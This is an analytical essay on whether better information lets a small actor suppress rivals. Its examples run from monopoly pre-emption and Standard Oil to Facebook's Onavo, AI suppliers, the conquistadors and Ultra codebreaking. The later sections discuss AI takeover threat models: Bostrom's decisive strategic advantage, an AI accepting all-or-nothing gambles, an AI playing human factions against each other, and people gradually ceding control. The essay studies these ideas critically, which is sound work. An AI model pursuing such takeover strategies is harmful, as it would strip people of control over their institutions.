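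American law depends on this distinction. *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a decision of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, explains that a firm may legally hold a monopoly and breaks the law only if it gains or keeps one by means other than outcompeting its rivals. But the same action may or may not count as outcompeting a rival. Suppose a bakery cuts the price of a loaf from £1.20 to 70p and the bakery next door closes. If each loaf costs the first bakery 60p to make, it has beaten a less efficient neighbour. If each loaf costs it 80p, it loses 10p on every sale, which may make sense only if it expects to raise the price after the neighbour closes.

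To judge whether a firm acted to suppress a rival, economists often ask whether the action would have been profitable even if the rival had survived. This test can mislead, because a newcomer may sell at a loss for years to build up customers and data, as Amazon did. Firms accused of suppression usually say they won fairly. In October 2026, Google was still telling an appeals court that the government's search case targets dominance it earned (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*).

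### Paying to stay alone

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained in 1982 why a monopolist will often pay more than anyone else for a technology that could end its monopoly. Suppose a monopolist expects to make £10 million over the life of a new patent. With the patent, an entrant could sell a competing product, and competition would leave each firm with £4 million. The entrant will pay up to £4 million for the patent. The monopolist will pay up to £6 million, because that is how much it would lose if the entrant got it. In general, the monopolist bids more whenever

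monopoly profit > incumbent's profit with a rival + entrant's profit

This is usually true, because two competitors undercut each other and so earn less in total than a single owner would. The monopolist may choose not to use the patent and still profit from owning it.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, notes that on this theory even a monopolist that is bad at research may outspend better rivals. If it must spend £1.40 for every £1 the entrant spends to make the same progress, it can match the entrant's £4 million with £5.6 million, which is still less than the £6 million at stake. This supports premise 5 but is awkward for the wider argument, since the monopolist holds down a cleverer rival because it has more to lose.

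The incentive can weaken when the outcome of research is uncertain. Suppose an invention would make the old product worthless and bring its owner £20 million. A challenger would gain the full £20 million, but the monopolist would gain only £10 million, because it would lose the £10 million it already makes. If somebody were certain to invent it on a known date, the monopolist would still bid as much as the challenger to avoid ending up with nothing. But if the date is uncertain, the monopolist keeps earning from the old product until someone succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry and may do less research than the challenger.

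Pre-emption also gets expensive when there are many possible entrants. If twenty start-ups each cost £1 million and only one will ever become a serious competitor, buying them all costs £20 million to protect £6 million. Better information can make pre-emption profitable, because a monopolist that can identify the future competitor need only buy that one, for £1 million, or for a few million if its owners also know its prospects.

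Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma found evidence of pre-emption in the drug industry. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), they followed more than 16,000 drug projects. When one company bought another, development was about 23 per cent less likely to continue if the buyer already had a competing drug than if it didn't. The effect was concentrated where the buyer faced little competition and its own patent had a long time left, which is where in theory it has most to protect. The purchases also tended to fall just below the size at which companies must notify the competition authorities.

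Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimate that only 5 to 7 per cent of the acquisitions they studied were meant to end a competing project. Drug companies don't need secret data to find these targets, because patent and clinical trial records are public years before a drug goes on sale. In other industries, a firm may need private information to spot a threat that early.

### The railroads and the South Improvement Company

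In the early 1870s, American oil refiners depended on railroads to bring them crude oil and carry their refined oil to the coast. A group of refiners that included John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil set up the South Improvement Company to make a secret deal with three railroads. The House of Representatives' *Proceedings in Relation to Trusts* reproduces the contract that the Pennsylvania Railroad signed on 18 January 1872.

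The railroad agreed to send the company a copy of every waybill for oil each day. A waybill named the sender and buyer and gave the quantity, destination and freight charge. The company would therefore have known exactly what its competitors sold and to whom. It would also have received a rebate on shipments of its own oil and an equal payment, called a drawback, on everyone else's.

The published rate for shipping crude oil from western Pennsylvania to New York was $2.56 a barrel. Members of the South Improvement Company were to receive a rebate of $1.06 on each barrel they shipped and a drawback of $1.06 on each barrel outsiders shipped. A draft agreement in *A History of the Rise and Fall of the South Improvement Company* describes the company's stockholders as owning more than two thirds of the country's refining capacity. If outsiders had shipped one barrel for every two of the members',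 outsiders would have paid $2.56 a barrel, while members would have paid $1.50 after the rebate and a net $0.97 after the drawback.

| | Outsider | Member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published rate | $2.56 | $2.56 |
| Rebate | none | −$1.06 |
| Drawback on outsiders' oil, per member's barrel | none | −$0.53 |
| Net cost | $2.56 | $0.97 |

The contract also bound the railroad to raise or lower its rates, as far as the law allowed, to protect the company from competition. It offered the same rebates to anybody who shipped as much oil and had equally good facilities, but if the members already had two thirds of the refineries, no outsider could have qualified.

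Most of the harm to rival refiners would have come from the payments, because few could survive for long with freight costs more than twice those of their competitors. The company would have needed the waybills simply to check how much the railroads owed it in drawbacks, but they would also have shown it which rivals were growing and where a change in rates would hurt them most.

No oil ever moved under the contracts. The Observatory's *The Oil War of 1872*, a chapter from Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil, describes how producers of crude oil formed a union when they learned of the plan and refused to sell to the refiners in it. Congress investigated and published the documents, and the railroads revoked the contracts and made a new agreement with the producers. The scheme failed because the refiners and railroads both depended on oil that the producers could refuse to sell.

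Rockefeller still gained much from those few weeks. Standard Oil bought most of its competitors in Cleveland, then the country's main refining city, while the plan threatened them. Tarbell says in The Observatory's *The Rise of the Standard Oil Company* that Rockefeller and his associates forced refiners to join or sell. The railroads had promised on 25 March to charge everyone the same, but The Observatory's *Laying the Foundations of a Trust* cites a statement by Rockefeller's partner Henry Flagler that Standard received a rebate of 25 cents a barrel from April to November. Montague, another early historian of the company, wrote that Standard controlled 95 per cent of the American oil business by 1878, and he thought the railroads deserved more of the blame.

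Historians still disagree about how Standard kept its position. Tarbell wrote that Standard went on collecting reports of its rivals' shipments, partly from railway clerks, and used them to offer the rivals' customers lower prices. In 1958 the economist John McGee went through the record of the government's antitrust case and found little sign that Standard drove out rivals by selling at a loss. He argued that this would have been foolish, because a firm with 90 per cent of sales that charges a cent below cost loses nine cents for every cent its rivals lose, and would do better to buy them. James Dalton and Louis Esposito reread the same record in 2007 and found considerable evidence of predatory pricing.

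The shipment reports matter to this dispute because they would have made a price war much cheaper for Standard. If Standard knew that a small refiner sold only in one town, it could cut prices only there. If both firms sold the same amount in that town, they would lose the same amount, and Standard had far more money to lose. Better information could make suppression affordable in this case, although Standard's size and special freight rates were probably still the main reasons it could hold rivals down.

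### Facebook, Onavo and WhatsApp

Facebook got similar information about its competitors from their users' phones. Onavo, an Israeli company, offered a free app that was supposed to save data and protect privacy. The app sent a phone's internet traffic through Onavo's servers, where the company could see which other apps people opened, how often, and for how long. Facebook first bought reports from Onavo, then bought the company in October 2013.

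In 2018 a committee of the British parliament published some of Facebook's internal charts. One from 2013 put WhatsApp at about 8.2 billion messages a day, compared with 3.5 billion for Facebook's own messaging on phones. In February 2014 Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion. The charts show that Facebook's managers were watching WhatsApp closely and had reason to worry about it, but not that Facebook would have missed it without Onavo. WhatsApp had about 450 million monthly users when Facebook agreed to buy it, and Facebook had bought Instagram in 2012, before it owned Onavo.

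The data was probably more useful for tracking smaller or more secretive competitors. Court documents unsealed in 2024 show that in 2016 Facebook's managers, frustrated that Snapchat encrypted its traffic, had Onavo's team find a way to read it. Instagram introduced its own version of Snapchat's disappearing Stories that summer. Copying a feature gives users more choice, so this looks more like competition than suppression, even if spying helped.

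Other companies and governments eventually limited what Facebook could learn this way. Apple made it withdraw the Onavo app from the App Store in 2018, and Facebook closed the service the following year. In 2023 an Australian court ordered two of its subsidiaries to pay A$20 million for not properly telling users what the app did with their data.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approved Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp when they happened, but sued in 2020 to undo them. It argued that Facebook, now called Meta, had kept a monopoly of "personal social networking" by buying the two companies instead of outcompeting them. A federal district court ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025).

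Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia decided the case entirely on whether Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial. He found that its apps had become much more like TikTok and YouTube. Only 17 per cent of the time Americans spend on Facebook, and 7 per cent of the time they spend on Instagram, now goes to posts from friends. Instead, they mostly watch short videos that an algorithm picks. In a market that included TikTok and YouTube, Meta had about 30 per cent of the time people spent. Even without YouTube, its share was 54 per cent and falling, and Boasberg noted that courts rarely find monopoly power below about 70 per cent.

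Boasberg's judgment left open whether Facebook bought WhatsApp to suppress a rival. The law the FTC relied on covers only present and imminent violations, so he would have reached the same verdict even if the purchases had suppressed competitors for several years until TikTok succeeded. Koenig (2026), in *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, reports that the FTC has appealed, arguing that the court should have considered Meta's position at the time the agency sued. Meta replied that it has no monopoly because it competes with TikTok and YouTube. Perlman (2026), in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, reports that the appeals court will hear the case in January 2027.

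TikTok's success is better evidence about premise 5 than the verdict is. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018, when Facebook was larger and better informed than any other social media company, and by early 2025 more than 170 million Americans used it each month. Facebook could see a threat and copy its short videos, but it couldn't stop people from preferring TikTok. Facebook also could buy WhatsApp only because the owners were willing to sell. And unlike the drug projects that Cunningham, Ederer and Ma studied, both Instagram and WhatsApp kept growing after Facebook bought them, so users kept the products even though they lost possible competitors to Facebook.

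### When a rival is also a customer

An AI company can get information directly from its competitors, because many of them are also its customers. A software firm may build a coding assistant on a developer's model while the developer sells an assistant of its own. The developer then knows how much its rival's product is growing and can read much of the data the product sends to the model, unless a contract or the law prevents this. It also controls the price and supply of the model. American Airlines was in a similar position when it ranked competitors' flights on its SABRE reservation system, and so was Google when it could see rivals' bids through its ad exchange.

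Suppliers openly restrict what competitors may do with their models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing ones, and Anthropic's forbid them from training a competing model without permission. Suppliers have an ordinary commercial reason for these terms, since a company can train a cheap model on an expensive one's answers (distillation) and copy much of its ability without paying for the research. The terms also slow the spread of the technology and protect the leaders from the imitators that Goldstein and Salib expect to keep prices low.

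Anthropic has also cut off rivals. In June 2025 it sharply reduced the supply of its models to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Two months later it withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models is normal in the industry. Neither company needed Claude to survive, since both could use other models, but a small firm that built its product around one supplier might have more trouble.

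A dispute in September 2026 raised the more serious possibility that a supplier could learn from a customer's unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent months trying to show that the equations describing how fluids move can "blow up", predicting infinite speeds. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 15 August the pair obtained a blowup for the Euler equations, which leave out friction, by applying a smooth outside force to the fluid.

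OpenAI then solved the harder Navier–Stokes problem, also with a smooth force. This problem includes friction and carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it began on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof in 88 hours.

Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after learning of his progress, and that hardly anyone else was using it. He asked the company whether it had trained the model on his Codex sessions and says he got no answer. But he also says he doesn't know whether it used his data and is not accusing anyone. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it. It gave different groups of agents every official version of the problem, two of which allow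 an outside force, and says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's.

The shared method is weak evidence of copying. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed earlier. OpenAI's agents could search a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found that strategy without seeing Buckmaster's drafts.

OpenAI's statements about its training data have been less consistent. It first said it could not rule out that de-identified data derived from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. TechCentral.ie's *Stokes, spoilers and the rise of ‘vibe mathing’* reports that on 10 September the company said an investigation had ruled this out. However, a statement that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon covers only Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months, a period that includes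 the breakthrough on 15 August but not the earlier work that led to it. Nobody outside OpenAI has established whether the earlier drafts reached its training data, or whether they would have made any difference. It is also unclear whether Buckmaster's account was under a business contract restricting how the company could use the drafts.

The two sides also disagree about what happened when they spoke on 6 September. Buckmaster says OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck wanted Alpöge's name left off the paper because he works for a rival. Washenko (2026) reports in *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* that Bubeck denies this. OpenAI says it had offered to publish at the same time and recognise the pair's priority.

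Both sides agree that a rumour was enough to prompt OpenAI's effort. OpenAI told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer about $15 million, which few mathematicians could afford. Researchers could once discuss a good idea with colleagues and still expect months or years to develop it, because others needed just as long. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that they may now have reason to stop sharing promising ideas. OpenAI's effort would be a form of suppression only if the company had set out to keep others from succeeding, and there is no evidence of that. Buckmaster and Alpöge still published their Euler result, and OpenAI accepts that they were the first to solve that version of the problem.

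Customers can protect themselves by telling the supplier less. NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'* reports that Buckmaster still uses AI tools but no longer gives them ideas he considers original. He worries that colleagues who review his research proposals might still paste them into a chatbot for a summary. A firm could instead run a freely available model on its own computers, where no supplier would see its work. If Goldstein and Salib are right about how quickly such models follow the best ones, the firm would be using a model about six months behind the best.

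## Domination outside markets: conquest and codebreaking

Courts and customers limited what Facebook and Google could do to their rivals. An invading army can ignore courts and has no customers to lose. If better knowledge and planning can overpower people with far greater numbers and wealth, the clearest examples should come from conquest and war.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The size of the lead required depends on what everybody else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

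Bostrom thinks an AI project could get this far ahead if its system went very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If one project is six months ahead of the next and the change takes five years, the two are never far apart. If the change takes one month, the leader has a vastly more capable system for five months before its rival's system starts the same change.

In *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) sets out Bostrom's other reasons before disputing them. Human organisations become less efficient as they grow, because staff pursue their own interests and information passes through more layers of management. An AI system whose parts all had the same goal could expand without most of that waste and would have no disloyal employees to leak its secrets. Even a rival that saw everything the leader did would need time to rebuild its own system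 around the better method.

An actor with a decisive advantage might still choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't try to conquer the world with them. Bostrom expects less restraint from an AI. Suppose an actor with 1 per cent of the world's resources could take a gamble that was equally likely to win it all of them or leave it with nothing. Most human leaders would refuse, because they already live well and have more to lose than to gain. An AI that valued every extra unit of resources equally would accept, since an even chance of everything is worth fifty times what it has now. Human leaders also have to persuade their colleagues, and they worry that they have misjudged their own strength. Wu replies that an AI with several goals might not want to rule the world.

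Wu also argues that rivals can usually find a way to resist before a leader finds a way to dominate. The American atomic monopoly may be an example, but people disagree about what it could have achieved. In Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities before the Soviet Union recovered from World War II. Another replied that the Soviet Union had kept fighting after losing much of its army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have defeated it. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within the country would have found it hard to do so.

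The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point about small groups in the same discussion. A team with a budget of $1 billion that became 10,000 times as productive would produce $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of the world's output in 2014. With a thousandfold improvement, the team would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets than to let it take theirs. As an exception, he allowed that a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might hold 90 per cent of what mattered if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than anything else.

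### Three small forces

Christiano's figures compare the team's strength with everyone else's. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues that this is the wrong comparison because a small force can win far more than its strength would suggest.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés took the emperor hostage and defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. The city's people then rose against him, and he lost many men escaping in the summer of 1520. He attacked again in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and the city fell that August.

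Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother. Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a peaceful meeting, then killed his retinue and seized him. For months Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner, then killed him and ruled through other Incas. Resistance continued until 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque had a more limited aim. Between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, he captured ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could control the trade through them.

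Kokotajlo thinks technology only partly explains these conquests. Steel, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured men could still die and powder was scarce. Afonso sometimes fought enemies who had more cannons than he had. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and full training in its use would have taken over Mexico.

In his view the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had learned elsewhere. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. Local rulers had never dealt with such invaders before. Atahualpa apparently didn't expect Pizarro to kidnap him in the middle of his own army.

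If this is right, an AI could take over without miraculous weapons if it were about as cunning, compared with its opponents, as Cortés was. But the conquerors' advantage came from experience, and no AI has experience of conquering the world. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might have the same effect as experience, though the three cases can't show that it would.

### Allies, epidemics and failed expeditions

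The historian Matthew Restall attributes little of the Spanish conquest to cunning. In a book passage reprinted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), he names disease, divisions among native peoples and steel as the main causes. He thinks the expeditions would probably have failed if any one of these had been missing. Guns were few, and their powder got wet, but a man with a steel sword could fight for hours against opponents with obsidian blades or clubs and come away with only bruises and light wounds. A reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* objects that Restall makes the conquerors too ordinary, since most came from a region where young men grew up riding and handling swords. That upbringing would have given them a real advantage, though mostly a physical one.

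Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, also argues that many native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. In the final attack on Tenochtitlan, the Spaniards' native allies outnumbered them by at least 80 to 1. Many of these allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades.

According to Cañizares-Esguerra's review, Restall argues in his later book *When Montezuma Met Cortés* that the Tlaxcalans chose the Spaniards' route to the capital and took them on a detour to Cholula, where they massacred the lords of a city that had recently deserted them for the Aztecs. Cortés later described the massacre as his own precaution against treachery. Restall also thinks Cortés was a mediocre commander, and points to his incompetent expeditions to Honduras and California, which suggest that his victory in Mexico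 was not due to genius.

Other historians increasingly agree that the Spaniards relied on local allies. Dyck's (2024) review of eight recent books, *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, concludes that it is misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires, because they didn't do it alone. Local leaders often sought the alliance for their own purposes.

Kokotajlo answers this in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, where he describes conquest as persuading people to obey. The conqueror starts small, and each victory brings new allies for the next battle. On this view, the Spaniards' advantage worked through the local armies. An AI could likewise advise one human faction against another and end up in charge of both.

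This is a good answer if Spanish skill brought the allies in, but the Tlaxcalans already had an enemy and needed only a useful partner. Kokotajlo wonders why no local ruler exploited the divisions among the Spaniards, who were fighting one another at the time. On Restall's account, the Tlaxcalans did use Cortés and got the victory they wanted, but they didn't get to rule Mexico afterwards. The Spaniards were able to break their agreements with their allies partly because more Spaniards kept arriving by ship while epidemics reduced the indigenous population.

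The role of disease in the victories themselves is harder to judge. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the new emperor within months of his taking power. Kokotajlo, replying to readers of his essay, points out that it arrived after Cortés had held one emperor hostage and escaped from the city, and that it struck his allies too. The city still had a huge army when he returned. In Peru, the epidemic came before Pizarro and killed the previous emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war.

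Even if disease had killed nine Aztecs in ten, the survivors would have outnumbered the first 500 Spaniards by hundreds to one. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his lesson might apply only in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. But a state that loses so many people also loses officers, messengers and farmers, so its power may fall by much more than its population. West Africa's history also suggests that disease matters. Disease killed the invaders there, and Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late 19th century, although they had known the coast since the 15th and had similar weapons and plenty of experience.

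Restall also says that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. Early campaigns in Yucatán and the mountains of Oaxaca failed, as did a journey into the Amazon. Dyck describes how Pedro de Alvarado, a former captain of Cortés with as much experience of conquest as anyone alive, tried to take the northern part of the Inca empire in 1534. Many of his party died in the snow crossing the Andes, and the survivors found that one of Pizarro's partners had arrived first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 but had lost it by 1556.

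Kokotajlo replies that the failed parties mostly found nothing worth conquering, because the Americas had only two big empires, and both fell. He also says he predicted that a third case must exist and found Afonso by looking for one, which is some protection against choosing only the successes. But Afonso failed to take Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513, so he never closed the route through the Red Sea. The Maya of Yucatán were also worth conquering but had no single ruler to kidnap, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

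| | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europeans at the start | about 500 | 168 | usually about 1,000 |
| Main technical lead | steel, horses | steel, horses | ships |
| Epidemic | during the war | before the invasion | none |
| Local divisions | Tlaxcala and others against the Aztecs | civil war | rival rulers |
| Earlier experience | Caribbean | Caribbean and Mexico | a century around Africa |

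The kidnapping of Atahualpa is the strongest evidence for a cognitive advantage. Pizarro knew what capturing an emperor could achieve, and holding Atahualpa protected him for months when the Inca armies could have destroyed him. In Mexico, local allies and the epidemic seem to explain more of the outcome than anything Cortés planned. Afonso's conquests best support Kokotajlo's argument that such victories didn't depend on disease, but Afonso had better ships, more support from home and an easier goal.

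The invaders' advantage also came more from what they already knew than from superior reasoning, so their opponents could learn it too. Dyck notes that Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. When the emperor Manco Inca rebelled in 1536, his forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But the Spaniards already held the capital, with local troops defending it, and he couldn't retake it.

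### Reading the enemy's messages

Allied codebreaking in the Second World War is much closer to a pure processing advantage. German forces sent many of their orders by radio, and anyone with a good receiver could pick them up. They encrypted these orders with Enigma, a machine that scrambled each letter according to settings called a key. Different parts of the forces had their own keys, about fifty at the peak, and changed them every midnight, so Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park had to work out the new ones each day. The intelligence they produced was called Ultra.

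The historian Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley and later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence. In a 1993 talk, *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, he said that Bletchley's staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 in early 1944. They built machines called Bombes to search for Enigma settings, and an early electronic computer, Colossus, for a more complicated German cipher. Even with this staff and machinery, the codebreakers needed captured material before the Bombes could break any keys except the air force's, so they depended on the navy and the army to get it.

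Ultra had little effect on the war before the middle of 1941. When Germany invaded Crete that May, the defenders had full details of the German plan in good time, according to *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992). They still lost the island, although they inflicted very heavy losses on the Germans.

The Mediterranean shows even more clearly that Ultra was only as useful as the forces that could act on it. From the summer of 1941, Bletchley read an Italian cipher that gave the movements of ships supplying Rommel's army in North Africa. The British increased their attacks until they were sinking half the ships that sailed. Then the Germans sent more aircraft and bombed Malta, the British base for these attacks. The decrypts kept coming, but for a time they were almost worthless. In October 1942, when Malta had recovered, the British sank 45 per cent of the cargo.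 Hinsley nevertheless thinks Ultra mattered less at El Alamein that month than Britain's roughly five-to-one advantage in tanks and aircraft.

The Battle of the Atlantic comes closest to an experiment, because Bletchley gained, lost and regained the ability to read the U-boats' messages. Britain depended on convoys of merchant ships, and when Bletchley could read the messages, the navy steered the convoys around the waiting U-boats.

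| Period | Could Bletchley read the Atlantic U-boats' messages? | Allied shipping losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March to June 1941 | not until June | 282,000 tons a month |
| July to December 1941 | yes | 120,000 tons a month |
| Autumn 1942 | no | a huge increase on the convoy routes |
| January and February 1943 | yes | a marked fall |
| March 1943 | mostly | close to a level Britain could not have sustained |
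| September to December 1943 | yes | less than a sixth of the March level |

According to Hinsley, steering convoys away from U-boats in 1941 saved about 350 ships. Germany also moved 21 U-boats to the Mediterranean that autumn, largely because Ultra had helped the British sink so many supply ships there. Early in 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to a new key, which Bletchley could not break until December. For much of that year they hunted off the American coast, so the losses there are weak evidence about the value of codebreaking. The effect of not being able to read their messages became clear when the U-boats returned to the convoy routes in the autumn.

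In March 1943 the Allies suffered heavy losses even though they could read many German naval messages. Germany had so many U-boats at sea that convoys had no safe way around them. The Allies recovered because they had more escorts, better radar and aircraft that could at last cover the middle of the ocean. These forces used Ultra intelligence to decide where to look, and in May the Germans withdrew from the North Atlantic.

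### Keeping the advantage secret

A steel sword works just as well after the enemy has seen it, but an enemy who learns of codebreaking can change the cipher. Hinsley says the Germans could have made their system safe, though not easily. The British therefore limited who could see Ultra and what they could do with it. Before attacking a supply convoy, for example, they often sent an aircraft to fly where the crew could see it, so that the Axis would think the aircraft had found the convoy.

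Such rules meant passing up some opportunities, but they could allow more attacks in the long run. If each attack based on Ultra had a 2 per cent chance of giving the secret away, the British could expect about 50 attacks before losing it. If letting the enemy see an aircraft before each attack cut the risk to 0.2 per cent, they could expect about 500. The owner of an AI system with the kind of hacking ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview would face a similar trade-off if they used it for spying.

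The Germans became suspicious several times and held inquiries, and the Italians warned them that the Allies behaved as though they were reading German messages. But the Germans trusted their machine and kept using it. The British kept the secret until the 1970s. For long periods, the Germans also read a British naval cipher used for convoys, and in the first half of 1942 they read reports from the American military attaché in Cairo, which helped Rommel. The British were also slow to notice that their messages weren't safe.

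### How far Ultra shortened the war

Hinsley said in 1993 that Germany would have lost even without Ultra, because the Soviet Union survived the invasion of 1941 and the United States joined the war that December, both before the great expansion of Ultra had taken full effect. But he thought Ultra was decisive in shortening the war. The summary of Loewe's talk *Bletchley Park Code Breaker 1942-45* (2013) gives Hinsley's estimate as two to four years. It also says he thought the outcome would have been uncertain without Ultra, which doesn't fit his 1993 account.

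The estimate depends on imagining a war that didn't happen, which Hinsley warned is easy to do badly. Two more years would have taken the war in Europe to May 1947. The United States had atomic bombs from August 1945 and might have used them to end the war sooner. The Soviet army could also have kept advancing from the east while the invasion of France was delayed.

John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, thinks the public overrates Bletchley. He told the BBC it was important but did not win the war (*Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'*). In a CNN interview reported by MyJoyOnline, he said intelligence never wins a war without force. Hinsley and Ferris differ in emphasis, but neither believes codebreaking let a weaker side defeat a stronger one. From December 1941 the Allies had more people, factories and oil than their enemies.

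### Positions that no intelligence can win

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* that a very intelligent actor with few resources can't win. He imagines a machine a hundred times smarter than any human playing chess with only its king and pawns. An ordinary player would beat it easily. He thinks a good human could also beat the machine at StarCraft, a strategy game where players build armies in real time, by starting 30 seconds earlier.

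Hoel describes a game called Conquer the World, in which a single agent must defeat every nation on earth. The agent starts with one unit on a map that its opponents already cover. Like Barak and Edelman, he argues that when results are hard to predict, intelligence counts for less and numbers and position matter more.

Ability can make up for some missing material even in chess. A version of the program Leela, trained to play without one of its knights, has beaten grandmasters in fast games. Nobody expects a program with only its king and pawns to beat a competent player, so Hoel is right that there is a limit. The limit depends on the game and on how much better one side is.

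The main weakness in Hoel's chess example is that it also leaves out recruitment, since chess pieces can't change sides. Cortés won by recruiting local warriors, and ended up with at least 80 of them for every Spaniard. An agent that can recruit its opponents doesn't have to beat them all from its starting position. Recruitment isn't necessarily easy, though. Cortés found people who already wanted to fight the Aztecs, and an AI would need humans who expected to gain from helping it.

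One of Hoel's readers questions the point about prediction. A plan that works under any conditions doesn't need a forecast, and an agent can steer a system it can't predict, as a thermostat keeps a house warm without predicting the weather. The reader also notes that Hoel says only that no strategy *consistently* conquers the world. Genghis Khan and Alexander the Great each came fairly close, although both were born into ruling families, and Alexander inherited a kingdom and one of the best armies of his time.

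Another reader doubts that an AI would start with so little. People might hand decisions over to it one by one because it decides better than they do, until they could no longer manage without it. It would then control money, machines and institutions before any conflict began. Hoel's argument applies best to an AI that people have not yet trusted with anything.

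## How long a lead lasts

An actor that won control would still have to keep it. Premise 6 therefore depends on two speeds: how quickly a lead helps its holder get further ahead, and how quickly everyone else catches up. A simple equation, meant only as an illustration, combines them:

dL/dt = (r − d) × L

A lead L grows at a rate r because having it helps extend it, and shrinks at a rate d as others catch up. If r is 0.5 a year and d is 0.8, the lead halves in about 2.3 years. If r is 1.0 and d stays at 0.8, the lead doubles in about 3.5 years.

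Leaders also make ordinary progress that doesn't depend on being ahead. If this adds v points of capability a year, the equation becomes

dL/dt = v + (r − d) × L

As long as d is larger than r, the lead now settles at v / (d − r) instead of shrinking to zero. The followers advance by d × L points a year and have L points to cover, so they stay 1/d years behind. If they trail by a year, d is about 1, and if they trail by three months, it is about 4. Someone is always ahead in such a field, but followers soon match each advance.

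### How fast rivals caught up in the past

The economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms in the 1980s how quickly their secrets got out. Rivals usually learned of a decision to develop a new product within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how a finished product worked within about a year. Copying a product took longer. In an earlier study of 48 products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as the original development and took about 70 per cent as long.

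Better ways of organising work can spread much more slowly, even when nobody hides them. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management consulting to Indian textile plants, which adopted practices such as recording why machines broke down and tracking their yarn. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. Factories elsewhere had used these practices for decades, but many of the Indian owners hadn't heard of them or didn't think they would be profitable. When the researchers returned eight or nine years later, the plants had dropped about half of the new practices.

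In a 2011 survey of research on productivity, Chad Syverson reported that businesses typically keep 60 to 80 per cent of a productivity advantage from one year to the next. At those rates, an advantage halves in 1.4 to 3.1 years. The real decline is probably slower, because a business that looks exceptional in one year's data may owe part of that to luck or measurement error.

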